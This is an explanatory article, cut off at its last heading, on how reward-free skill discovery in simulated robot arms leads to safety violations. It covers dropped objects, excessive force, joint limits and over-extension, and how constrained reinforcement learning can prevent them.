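# Safety constraint violations in robot skills discovered by unconstrained reinforcement learning

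## Skills, discovery without a task reward, and safety limits

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. An engineer usually writes the reward for one task, such as lifting a cube. Skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning that uses no task reward. The learning algorithm instead computes its own reward, which is high for varied or far-reaching behaviour, and the robot learns a set of behaviours for later use.

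A reward for variety usually includes no penalty for damage. A simulated robot arm can therefore learn skills in which it pushes an object off the table, presses too hard, or stretches to its joint limits. Engineers call such events safety constraint violations. They matter because skills are meant to be reused, and an unsafe skill remains unsafe in later tasks.

### An arm, a table and a cube

*SLIM* (Emukpere, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulated a scene simple enough to serve as an example throughout. A Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm with a gripper, stands on a table beside a 5 cm cube. Each attempt, or episode, begins with the arm in the same pose and the cube at a random position and orientation inside a 24 by 24 cm square. The physics simulator, Isaac Gym, ran 5,000 copies of the scene in parallel.

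The *state* describes the scene at one moment. Here it consists of 42 numbers: the positions and velocities of the joints, the position and orientation of the cube and of the end-effector (the hand end of the arm), and how fast both move and turn. The *action* is what the robot does next, and here it consists of seven numbers. Six specify a small shift and rotation of the end-effector, which a lower-level controller converts into joint torques. The seventh opens or closes the gripper.

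A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each possible action a in state s. In all the work discussed here, it is a neural network. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and the algorithm computes a reward. Training aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

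The reward for a single step is a poor guide to what the arm should do, because moving the gripper towards the cube may earn nothing now but make a grasp possible twenty steps later. Most of these algorithms therefore train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the policy's expected return from a given state. Training then makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if they turn out worse. A critic can also be trained on a signal that marks unsafe states instead of on reward. It then estimates how likely the current behaviour is to end in a violation, and researchers call it a safety critic.

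### One policy, many skills

An ordinary policy produces one way of behaving. To get many from a single network, researchers give it an extra input, a short list of numbers z called the *skill vector*, and write the policy as π(a|s,z). With the arm and the cube in the same starting position, one value of z might make the arm push the cube to the left, and another might make it lift the cube. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill as a policy that takes such an input and changes the state of the environment in a consistent way.

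During training the algorithm draws z at random. Eysenbach and colleagues draw it from a finite set of labels at the start of each episode and hold it until the episode ends. They also keep the distribution of z fixed, which matters because an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned the distribution along with the skills. In their comparison on a simulated running robot, that method soon sampled only a handful of skills because it sampled the more diverse ones more often, so only those kept improving.

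Work on robot arms uses a continuous skill vector, z. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, sample z from a Gaussian and scale it to length one, which makes every direction on a sphere equally likely. Restricting z to the sphere makes a second policy that later chooses z less likely to pick a value unlike any in training. Emukpere and colleagues use directions in six dimensions, which correspond roughly to displacements of position and orientation. Both studies change z in the middle of an episode. Kim and colleagues run three skills of 100 steps each, because whoever reuses the skills will want to switch between them.

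Eysenbach and colleagues give several reasons for wanting a stock of skills at all:

- Some tasks pay a reward only at the goal, and random motion may never reach it.
- Long tasks become shorter when each decision launches a whole skill instead of one small movement.
- Human judgement of behaviour is expensive, while interaction with a simulator is nearly free.
- Reward functions that elicit the intended behaviour are hard to write.

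*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to reuse skills: the skill policy is frozen after training, and a second policy reads the state and outputs z. For a downstream task such as moving a box to a target position, Kim and colleagues reward the second policy with the negative of the distance to the target. The second policy never commands the joints, so the frozen skill policy produces every movement the arm makes. The downstream task therefore benefits from good skills but also inherits their faults.

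The *discovery reward* replaces the task reward in the first stage. In the version by Eysenbach and colleagues, a separate network predicts z from the visited states. The reward is high when z is easy to identify, so different skills drift towards different states. Both arm studies use a version that puts more weight on distance. A *skill encoder*, the network φ, maps each state to a point in a learned space, and the reward is high when that point moves far in the direction of z.

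Neither version specifies which states are good. Eysenbach and colleagues obtained skills on simulated legged robots that included running and hopping, but also falling over, which is clearly distinguishable from running.

### Writing a limit into the objective

To make safety part of the problem, someone must first specify which states are unsafe. The *safety indicator* I(s) is a function that is 1 if state s breaks any stated limit and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues set it to 1 when, for instance, the object leaves the robot's reachable workspace or a contact force of 100 N or more acts on the robot. A *violation* occurs when the robot or an object enters a state where the indicator is 1. Damage that the stated limits don't cover is not a violation, so scratching the table counts only if someone has listed it.

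The usual framework for combining such a list with a reward is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process is the setting already described, with states, actions, rewards and a rule for what happens next. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit:

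$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward, J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost, and d is the largest cost the designer will accept. In safe skill discovery, the reward is the discovery reward and the cost can be the safety indicator. Because d then limits a discounted sum, the designer must divide the tolerated fraction of unsafe time by 1 − γ to get d. With γ = 0.99, a policy that spends 5% of its time in unsafe states has an expected cost of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, and a designer who will tolerate 1% should set d to 1. Kim and colleagues avoid this conversion by limiting the probability that a visited state is unsafe.

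Both forms restrict only an average, so they allow occasional excesses. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast them with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, and give the example of a robot arm's torque limits, where one excess can cause irreversible damage. In skill discovery, the average also runs over skills. If one skill in a hundred is always unsafe and the other ninety-nine never are, the repertoire as a whole is unsafe 1% of the time and meets a 1% limit. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025), which studies a four-legged robot, rules this out in principle by requiring the expected cost to stay within its limit for each skill separately.

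Standard reinforcement learning has no direct way to handle a side condition, so most methods convert it into a penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[\,J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\,\big]$$

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the "price" of violating the constraint. After each round of training, the algorithm adds α(J_c − d) to λ, where α is a small step size, and never lets λ fall below zero. If the limit d is 1, the measured cost J_c is 5 and α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.4. Once the cost drops below the limit, λ falls again. Under suitable mathematical conditions, this procedure reaches the solution to the original constrained problem. Those conditions are not guaranteed to hold for a neural network trained in a contact-rich simulation, so experimenters still have to measure how often the finished policy breaks a limit.

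For a given λ, the policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose that sliding the cube over the table's edge earns 3 units more discovery reward than stopping short, and leaves the cube in unsafe states for ten steps. Ignoring discounting, the policy scores higher by sliding the cube over the edge when λ is 0.2, and by stopping short when λ is 0.4.

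### What "unconstrained" means

Unconstrained skill discovery uses the first formula without its side condition, or equivalently the second with λ fixed at zero, so its objective has no penalty for unsafe states. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses "unconstrained" in this sense and identifies the "unconstrained nature" of skill discovery as something to address to make unsafe skills rarer.

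The simulator still enforces physics. Gravity acts on the cube, solid bodies push each other apart, and an arm cannot reach further than its links allow. A cube that crosses the edge of the table falls, but the reward does not penalize the fall.

An "unconstrained" method may well have two other restrictions, which can cause confusion. Emukpere and colleagues confine each arm command to a fixed range, which limits the size of each movement but not where a series of movements takes the arm. Many discovery objectives also place a mathematical constraint on the skill encoder. For example, Park, Oh and colleagues require two successive states to lie at most one unit apart in the encoder's space. This constraint is unrelated to safety and stops the encoder from inflating distances to collect reward.

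### Violations during training and violations in the finished skill

Errors made during trial-and-error learning matter more on a real robot than in simulation. When a simulated arm sweeps its cube to the floor, the simulator resets the scene and only a little computing time is lost. On a real robot, the same event can break something. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, therefore separate safe exploration during training from respect for safety constraints during deployment. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, use the same distinction to organise their survey of robots that work in sustained contact with objects. A method can achieve the second aim without the first. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observe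 that much research yields a policy that is safe after training, while safety during training remains an open problem.

When skills are discovered in simulation, safety violations during training are harmless and probably useful, because a safety critic can hardly learn to predict falls without examples of them. Kim and colleagues attribute the fast rise in safety in their experiments partly to the increasingly diverse experience that the discovery reward produces. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) takes a similar approach, letting a policy try potentially unsafe behaviour inside a learned model of the world, while a cautious backup policy can take over in the real one.

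For part of their work, Grillotti and colleagues collected five hours of data on a real Unitree A1, the four-legged robot mentioned above. A fall can damage the robot, so they marked upright postures as safe and constrained the skills accordingly.

Resetting the scene does not remove a violation that has become part of a finished skill, because the behaviour is stored in the policy's weights and returns whenever the policy is given that skill's z. Kim and colleagues trained second policies on several box-moving tasks, once with skills from unconstrained discovery and once with skills from constrained discovery. The safety rate (the share of episodes without any violation) stayed near zero on every task with the unconstrained skills, but was high with the constrained ones. The task reward had no safety term in either case, so the difference came from the skills. The comparison does not show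 how far a second policy could have avoided the bad skills if its own reward had penalised violations.

Measuring task success won't reveal the problem either. When Emukpere and colleagues trained their method without its safety reward, the arm learned to over-extend itself. A second policy could still use those skills to solve both test tasks efficiently, so checking only whether the cube reached its target would not have revealed the over-extension.

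Researchers began treating this as a separate problem only recently. *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks* introduced "safe skill discovery" in 2022, and Kim and colleagues introduced "safety-aware skill discovery" in 2023. The two abstracts are so similar that the papers are evidently stages of one project. Kim and colleagues knew of few earlier studies that formally examined safety in skill discovery, and few later ones have tested it on robot arms. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* uses simulated agents that avoid hazards and push boxes around a room, and Grillotti and colleagues use a walking robot. Most of the direct evidence on arms comes from two simulated set-ups, the two-armed AMBIDEX robot of Kim and colleagues and the single Panda arm of Emukpere and colleagues. These set-ups are not fully independent, since the two papers share an author and the second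 project built on the first one's code.

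## Why rewards for diversity lead to unsafe skills

The discovery reward in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) depends only on whether an observer could tell the skills apart. The reward used on the two simulated arms also depends on how far things move, so an arm trained on it is much more likely to knock its cube off the table than one trained with DIAYN.

### A reward for being distinguishable

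DIAYN starts from the *mutual information* between states and skills, which is the amount by which seeing a state reduces uncertainty about z:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about z before observing the robot's state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after observing one state. The algorithm draws z from a fixed distribution, so H(Z) never changes. Mutual information can therefore rise only if z becomes easier to infer from the state.

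The exact value requires p(z|s), the true probability that skill z was running when the robot visited state s. Nobody can sum over all states and skills to get it, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a network q(z|s), the discriminator, to estimate it. This gives a lower bound:

$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because no estimate can, on average, give the skill that was really running a higher log-probability than the true distribution does. Training the discriminator narrows the gap. Training the policy raises the right-hand side, with the expression in brackets as the reward for each step:

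$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

Suppose there are ten equally likely skills, so p(z) is 0.1. An untrained discriminator also gives each skill a probability of 0.1, so the reward is zero. If it gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 2.20. The maximum reward for any state is log 10, or about 2.30, when the discriminator is certain of the right skill.

An arm can earn nearly the maximum reward of 2.30 per step without touching the cube. If each of the ten skills holds the gripper a few centimetres from the next, the joint positions are enough to identify the skill. Sweeping the cube to the floor earns no more. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, call such slight variations a "lower-hanging fruit" than large movements. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point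 out that mutual information also stays the same under any invertible rescaling of the states. Skills that differ by a millimetre therefore earn as much as skills that differ by a metre, provided the discriminator can tell them apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew that skills need to differ only slightly for the discriminator to tell them apart, so their full objective adds a bonus for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. Each skill must then stay far enough from the others that its random actions don't lead it into states where the discriminator confuses them. Extra distance beyond that minimum still adds no reward.

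Experimental results are mostly consistent with the algebra. In 2022, Park and colleagues measured how far simulated legged robots ended up from their starting state, and on two of the robots, DIAYN's skills changed the state less than random actions did. When a second policy used DIAYN's skills to jump hurdles, its score fell as skill discovery continued, because the skills drifted towards static poses. In Park and colleagues' 2023 experiments on a simulated Fetch arm, a single arm with a gripper, DIAYN's skills moved the gripper but did not manipulate the object.

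### A reward for distance

The 2022 paper introduced Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, or LSD, whose reward both arm studies use. Its derivation begins with the same kind of bound. For a continuous z, let q be a normal distribution with unit variance. Its logarithm is then, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance between z and the network's prediction. Let that prediction be Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), the displacement in the skill encoder's space between the first and last states of an episode. Expanding the square gives

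$$-\tfrac12\|z-\Delta\|^2=\Delta^\top z-\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

The term Δᵀz is large when the displacement points along z. The term ½‖Δ‖² penalizes long displacements, and ½‖z‖² is constant on average. If z has length one, a displacement of length L along z earns a reward of L − L²/2, ignoring the constant. The reward is 0.5 at L = 1 and falls to zero at L = 2, so overshooting reduces the reward.

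LSD deletes the term that penalizes length. The score is then simply L, which has no peak. To stop the encoder from inflating distances, LSD requires it to be *1-Lipschitz*: two states can lie no further apart in the encoder's space than they do in reality. The reward for one step, from state s to state s′, is

$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel and only the displacement Δ remains. If r_t is the reward for step t and z has length one, then

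$$r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}=\Delta^\top z\;\le\;\|\Delta\|\;\le\;\|s_T-s_0\|$$

The total reward cannot exceed the straight-line distance between the first and last states, so shaking the cube back and forth earns nothing overall. Training the encoder and the policy together pushes the total towards this limit, which the policy can raise only by finishing further from the first state.

The cancellation is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor below one, the same displacement earns a higher return if it happens earlier, which favours fast movement. A fixed episode length also favours speed, because going further in the same number of steps means going faster. *Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu et al., 2024) attributes a four-legged robot's aggressive, high-speed skills to this objective, which always maximizes the length of the displacement.

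"Distance" here means distance in whatever numbers the encoder receives. When the Fetch arm's encoder received the full state, LSD ignored the object much as DIAYN did, because moving the gripper and joints was an easier way to cover distance. Researchers usually avoid this by showing the encoder only the object, as Kim and colleagues did with their two-armed robot. The reward then depends entirely on where the object ends up. On a Fetch pick-and-place task with this restriction, LSD learned to pick up the object in only three of eight runs, and Park and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that it "mostly just throws the object away".

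### A cube near the edge of a table

Put a cube 0.4 m from the edge of a table 0.75 m high, and let the state be the cube's position in metres. Pushing the cube to the edge moves it 0.4 m, so the episode can earn at most 0.4. Knocking it to the floor directly below the edge moves it

$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.75^2}=0.85\text{ m}$$

and the ceiling more than doubles. The skill earns the full 0.85 only if z points from the starting position towards that spot on the floor. The table below gives the reward for other directions, assuming that the encoder passes the coordinates through unchanged (which the Lipschitz condition permits). In its last row the cube leaves the edge at 1 m/s. The fall lasts 0.39 s, so the cube lands another 0.39 m away.

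| What happens to the cube | z horizontal, towards the edge | z slanting down to the floor below the edge | z straight up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the edge | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Drops straight down from the edge | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| Leaves the edge at 1 m/s | 0.79 | 1.03 | −0.75 |

A skill whose z is horizontal gains reward from the cube's extra horizontal travel, not from the drop itself, and nothing in its reward keeps the cube on the table. Only skills whose z points upwards lose reward when the cube falls.

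Falls also resemble one another, which limits how much a method that needs distinct skills can gain from them. Pushes to opposite edges of the table are 180° apart. If the cube starts 0.4 m from both edges, its displacements to the floor on either side are only 56° apart, because both point mostly downwards.

The limit is stricter when the reward is averaged over skills. LSD and its successors use values of z that average to zero. In the 2022 paper, Park and colleagues show that without a zero average, the policy can go to the same distant state whatever z is and still collect reward on average. With a zero average, a movement common to all skills adds nothing to the average reward. For example, consider two skills, z = +1 and z = −1, and an encoder that measures how far the cube has dropped. If both skills knock the cube to the floor, they earn +0.75 and −0.75, an average of zero. If only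 the z = +1 skill does, and the other leaves the cube where it was, the average is 0.375. So the reward favours a repertoire in which some skills drop the cube over one in which every skill does.

The units also matter. Kim and colleagues describe the box to the encoder by its position and the nine entries of a rotation matrix. A quarter turn changes those entries by a Euclidean distance of 2. If positions are in metres and nothing rescales them, a quarter turn on the table counts for more than twice as much as the whole fall in the example. When Kim and colleagues tightened their safety limit, the discovery reward at the end of training was not significantly correlated with the safety rate. This seems to conflict with the distance argument, but the large effect of rotation may help explain it. Kim and colleagues did not expect the result to carry over to other discovery rewards, constraints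 or robots.

### Measuring distance in time or in difficulty

Later methods keep LSD's reward and change the distance that limits the encoder. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, use *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps in which the robot can get from one state to another. Their main motive was camera images, where the difference between two sets of pixel values says little about how far apart two scenes are. The constraint becomes

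$$\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1\quad\text{for any two successive states}$$

so an episode of T steps can earn at most T when z has length one.

For the cube, this makes the fall less rewarding relative to the push. Suppose the policy acts 20 times a second and needs at least two seconds to push the cube to the edge. The reward for the push is then up to 40, and the fall, which takes about eight steps, adds at most 8. The fall therefore raises the maximum reward by a fifth, whereas under LSD it more than doubled it.

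This figure would be the same if the cube could come back. Temporal distance depends on direction, so the cube is eight steps from the floor on the way down but can't return unless the arm can reach it there. Distance in the encoder's space is the same both ways, so the shorter temporal distance limits it. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues say this may be too restrictive in environments with highly asymmetric transitions, and they suggest a distance that depends on direction to address coverage rather than safety. For safety, the restriction helps slightly, because it stops an irreversible event from counting as a very large distance. But METRA still gives more reward for ending further away in time, and has no term for what happens to the cube on landing.

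Controllability-aware Skill Discovery, or CSD, is the method of the 2023 Fetch experiments. It measures distance by how unusual a change is for the current skills. A second network predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), and the distance is

$$d(s,s')=(s'-\mu(s))^\top\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s))$$

In one dimension, this is the squared deviation from the prediction divided by the variance. Early in training, the gripper might typically vary by 2 cm per step and the cube, which the arm rarely touches, by 0.1 cm. A deviation of 1 cm then counts as 0.25 for the gripper and 100 for the cube. Once the arm has learned to push the cube and the cube typically varies by 1 cm, the same deviation counts as only 1 for the cube, and other changes become relatively more rewarding.

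CSD draws the arm to objects without anyone specifying which of the encoder's inputs matter. In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, CSD's skills covered ten on average, compared with four for DIAYN and two for LSD. One of the 13 tasks is called "KettleFall", so a toppled kettle apparently counts as a success.

It is hard to say whether CSD makes damage more or less likely. The first time a cube goes over the edge, the change is about as unusual as anything the arm can cause, so the maximum reward for it is high. That maximum drops as falls become common. Lifting is also unusual at first, and it takes more control. With the encoder restricted to the object, CSD learned to pick it up in all eight runs of the task on which LSD mostly threw it. That is encouraging, but the experiments measured how much of the workspace the object reached and how well a second policy could reuse the skills,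 not safety. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that CSD might miss slow-moving skills, since it still favours large changes of state.

### Three causes that are easy to run together

One cause is specific to rewards for distance, which are highest for extreme behaviour. If the task is to move the cube to a mark in the middle of the table, pushing it too far loses reward, but LSD has no such penalty. The 2022 paper notes that the skills depend on the shape of the region the robot can reach, and for an arm the boundary of that region is where the joints approach their limits and the table ends. When Emukpere and colleagues left out their safety reward, the arm over-extended itself for this reason.

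A separate cause is the lack of a penalty for damage, which is often missing from task rewards too. LSD alone frequently knocked the cube off the table. Emukpere and colleagues changed little else when they added a penalty for unsafe states and a separate critic to learn from it. The cube then stayed on the table, although it moved in less varied ways. The diversity reward still favoured extremes, but the penalty outweighed it. Without a penalty, skills can also cause damage that earns no reward. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that an observer cannot tell how hard an arm grips a cup if the cup does not move. The 42 numbers in the cube scene include no contact force, so the discriminator can be unable to distinguish a crushing grip from a gentle one.

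Irreversible events harm learning by cutting practice short. If a box leaves the arm's reach at step 60 of a 300-step episode, the arm gets no practice handling it in the remaining 240 steps. This most affects skills that need long contact, such as grasping and lifting, which might have replaced shoving. The skill that caused the loss doesn't necessarily earn less reward. When one skill runs for the whole episode, LSD's total reward depends only on where the object ends up, so a skill that has already sent the box as far as it will go loses no reward when the box is out of reach.

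Kim and colleagues run three skills in a row, so in principle the robot loses reward if the box falls during the first, because the other two can earn nothing from a box they can't reach. That loss was evidently too small to prevent falls, since their unconstrained skills kept pushing the box out of the workspace. Discounting may partly explain this, since it shrinks the reward that the later skills could have earned.

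A rim around the table would separate these causes. The cube could no longer fall, and practice would continue to the end of the episode. A distance reward would still lead the arm to push the cube to the rim, and without a penalty for force, nothing would stop the arm from pressing the cube against it.

### Is diversity itself unsafe?

DIAYN rewards skills only for being distinguishable from one another. In the cube scene, Emukpere and colleagues found that it hardly interacted with the cube. If rewarding variety were enough to send objects to the floor, DIAYN should have done so too. Rewarding distance therefore seems to contribute more to object damage than rewarding variety does.

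DIAYN can still produce unsafe skills. Falling takes a legged robot little effort, so the same reward that produces skills that don't move a cube can teach a walking robot to fall, as the falling skills mentioned earlier show. A simulated one-legged hopper also learned to dive.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in small grid worlds, DIAYN's best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, and that each skill spends equal time in every state of its share. If 5% of the squares were unsafe, perfectly optimized skills would together spend 5% of their time on them rather than avoid them. In practice, trained robot arms stop far short of this solution, because a handful of nearby postures already earns almost the full reward.

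DIAYN's skills barely touch the cube, which also makes them of little use for moving it. A second policy using these skills could not solve both of the cube tasks set by Emukpere and colleagues. Showing the discriminator only the cube would force contact, but in that scene the cube starts anywhere in a 24 cm square. A 3 cm push would not reveal which skill was running, because the cube might have started where it ended up. Each skill would have to move the cube to its own region from any starting point. That requires larger movements, though the reward would not favour pushing the cube off the table over leaving it at a distinct place on the table.

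## Kinds of violation in simulated robot arms

The two main sources of evidence on violations are Emukpere and colleagues' experiments with a Panda arm and a cube, and Kim and colleagues' experiments with AMBIDEX, a simulated robot with two arms and 14 joints in all. Kim and colleagues used Isaac Gym to run 16,000 parallel copies of a scene with the robot, a table and a box, advancing each copy 100 times per simulated second. They wanted the robot to learn two-handed skills such as pushing, grasping, flipping and turning the box.

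Each team wrote its own list of limits for the safety indicator:

| Limit | Kim and colleagues, AMBIDEX | Emukpere and colleagues, Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Unsafe beyond 95% of the physical limit | Listed |
| Joint speed | Unsafe above 10 rad/s | Listed |
| Hand speed | Unsafe above 2 m/s | Listed |
| Contact force on the robot | Unsafe at 100 N or more | Not listed |
| Self-collision | Not listed | Listed |
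| Workspace | Unsafe if the object leaves the robot's reach | Listed |

Emukpere and colleagues name their limits without giving thresholds, and their "workspace limits" could apply to the cube, the hand or both. Neither team counts violations by kind. On AMBIDEX, an episode counts as unsafe if the robot breaks any of the five limits even once, so the near-zero safety rate of the unconstrained skills doesn't show which limits the robot broke most often. The researchers' descriptions of the skills are more informative about this than the safety rates.

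### Lost and dropped objects

A robot loses an object when it pushes the object beyond the reach of its hands. Under the AMBIDEX limits, a box just out of reach on the far side of the table is as much a violation as a box on the floor.

A reward for distance favours moving the box far, and a hard shove is an easy way to do that. A box that leaves the hand at speed v slides v²/(2μg) before friction stops it, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, so if μ is 0.3, a box released at 1 m/s slides 17 cm and a box released at 2 m/s slides 68 cm. The robot cannot correct the box's path after it leaves the hand.

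The best-documented violation is losing the object the robot is manipulating. On AMBIDEX, unconstrained skills constantly pushed the box out of reach. On the Panda, Emukpere and colleagues drew 100 random skill vectors for LSD, traced the cube's path over 200 steps for each, and saw the cube fall frequently.

None of the five limits covers a drop inside the workspace. The box is still within reach, and the force limit applies to contact forces on the robot, not to the impact between the box and the table. If the box slips from AMBIDEX's hands 30 cm above the table, it lands at about 2.4 m/s, which could break something fragile. Protecting the object requires another limit, for example on its landing speed.

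### Excessive force

Large forces arise when a hand strikes or squeezes an object. To accelerate a 1 kg box to 2 m/s in 20 ms of contact, a hand must push with an average force of 100 N, which is the AMBIDEX limit. Halving the contact time doubles the force. The hard shoves that move a box farthest are therefore also likely to exceed the limit.

Squeezing has a weaker link to the reward. Two hands can lift a box between them by friction alone, and with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a 1 kg box needs about 16 N from each hand. Squeezing harder doesn't move the box any further, but it lets the robot swing the box faster without dropping it, and an unconstrained reward doesn't penalize the extra force. It also doesn't penalize an arm for pressing a box against the table, even though pressing may earn no reward.

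Kim and colleagues found that AMBIDEX's unconstrained skills applied forces above the 100 N threshold. In the constrained skills they examined, the robot handled the box without excessive force and kept it within reach. The Panda has no matching observation because its safety limits do not include force. A skill that grinds the cube into the table could therefore count as perfectly safe in the Panda's safety figures.

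### Joint and speed limits

A joint can turn only so far before it hits a mechanical stop. A motor that keeps driving against the stop strains its gears, and a fast joint hits the stop hard. Kim and colleagues set their position limit slightly inside the physical one, with a margin of 8.5° for a joint that can turn 170° either way.

That margin is enough for a slow joint but very little for a fast one. At the permitted 10 rad/s, the joint crosses 8.5° in 15 ms, which is less than two simulation steps. It would have to brake at about 340 rad/s² to stop in time. A policy can therefore keep the joint within the speed limit up to the edge of the margin and still have no realistic chance of avoiding the stop.

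The limits on joint speed and hand speed matter at different joints. If the hand is 70 cm from the shoulder, turning the shoulder at 2.9 rad/s moves the hand at 2 m/s, so the hand reaches its speed limit long before the shoulder does. When a wrist joint 15 cm from the fingertips turns at 10 rad/s, it moves them at only 1.5 m/s, so the wrist reaches its speed limit first.

A discovery reward can favour both kinds of violation even when its encoder receives only the object's pose. Moving an object as far as possible tends to require extreme joint angles, and fixed episode lengths and discounting favour speed. If the encoder also receives the joint angles, the arm can collect reward by swinging its joints across their full range without touching anything.

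There is less evidence of joint-angle and speed violations than of lost objects. Kim and colleagues highlight lost boxes and excessive force in AMBIDEX's unconstrained skills, but do not report joint angles or speeds separately. Skills that shove boxes off the table probably break a speed limit sometimes, but neither study measures how often.

### Self-collision

In a self-collision, one part of the robot hits another. A single arm can fold its hand into its base or upper arm. A two-armed robot can also strike one arm with the other, and two-handed manipulation keeps the hands close together.

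Suppose AMBIDEX holds a 30 cm wide box by pushing inwards with 50 N on each side, and the box slips out. If each hand behaves like a 2 kg mass and the policy keeps pushing, the hands meet in the middle after about 0.11 s, each moving at 2.7 m/s. This gives the policy roughly 11 simulation steps to react. The hands exceed the 2 m/s speed limit during those steps, so the indicator would probably mark this accident as unsafe before they touched.

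Kim and colleagues name self-collision among the hardware constraints that a robot must strictly satisfy, but none of their five tested limits refers to it. Their force limit would catch a violent collision between the arms if the simulator computes contacts between the robot's own links, but a slow collision could go undetected. For example, two arms rubbing against each other at 40 N would not exceed the limit. Emukpere and colleagues do list self-collision, but their robot has only one arm, so it has fewer ways to hit itself.

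If the encoder receives only the object's state, a self-collision earns no reward and is at most a by-product of moving the object. The reward is more likely to cause self-collisions when the encoder receives the arm's posture, because folded postures are among the most distant ones available. Neither team describes a self-collision in its unconstrained skills. Self-collision is on the list because of how robots are built, and how often it occurs in discovered skills is unknown.

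### Over-extended postures

An arm over-extends when it stretches so far that its elbow is almost straight. Neither list includes this posture, but a stretched arm easily breaks limits that are on the lists. In an arm with two 40 cm links, straightening the elbow through its last 20° adds only 1.2 cm of reach. So if the hand moves outwards at 0.5 m/s, the elbow has to turn at about 7 rad/s when it is 20° from straight and about 14 rad/s at 10°. The elbow then breaks the AMBIDEX joint-speed limit while the hand moves at a quarter of its permitted speed.

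A straight arm is also unyielding along its own length. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how to calculate a robot's *effective mass*, which is the mass that another body feels when the robot hits it in a given direction:

$$m_u(q)=\big(u^\top J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^\top u\big)^{-1}$$

Here q is the list of joint positions, u is a unit vector in the direction of contact, M describes how the robot's mass is distributed over its joints, and the matrix J converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. When the arm is straight and u points along it, no joint can move the hand in that direction. The expression in brackets approaches zero, so the effective mass grows without bound. A real arm flexes a little, which keeps the effective mass finite, but a collision with the end of a stretched arm is still much harsher than one would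 expect from the weight of the hand.

When Emukpere and colleagues removed their safety reward and the Panda over-extended itself, they kept a reward for bringing the hand close to the cube. This reaching reward encourages the hand to follow the cube wherever it goes, so the over-extension can't be attributed to the discovery reward alone. The reaching reward may also explain why this version over-extended the arm, while LSD without it mainly lost cubes. The arm can shove a cube away without following it, but to carry a cube to the edge of the workspace, it has to reach that far itself.

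### Limits that depend on the task

Kim and colleagues regard their limits on contact force, hand speed, joint position and joint speed as applying to every task. They treat the limit on the object's position as specific to the task, since a robot that throws an object has to let it leave its hands and perhaps its reach. They note that training with a limit shared by all the planned tasks can make learning more efficient, but the resulting skills no longer suit every task.

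The division makes sense for joint limits, which come from the hardware, but less clearly for hand speed and force. A thrown object leaves the hand at roughly the hand's speed, and at 2 m/s it can travel at most about 0.4 m before it returns to the height of release. AMBIDEX could toss a box a short way under its "universal" limits, but it couldn't throw one across the table. The force limit also rules out some ordinary work. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, two hands limited to 100 N each can lift a box of at most about 6 kg by squeezing its sides. A warehouse robot would need a higher force limit, and a robot that handles eggs would need a much lower one.

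If the limit is too strict for a later task, the second policy can do little about it, because it can only choose among skills that obeyed the limit in training, while a limit that is too loose makes every task riskier. The designer has to choose the limit before knowing what the tasks will be, which is awkward because the method's main attraction is that nobody needs to specify tasks in advance.

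### How 100 N compares with limits for contact with people

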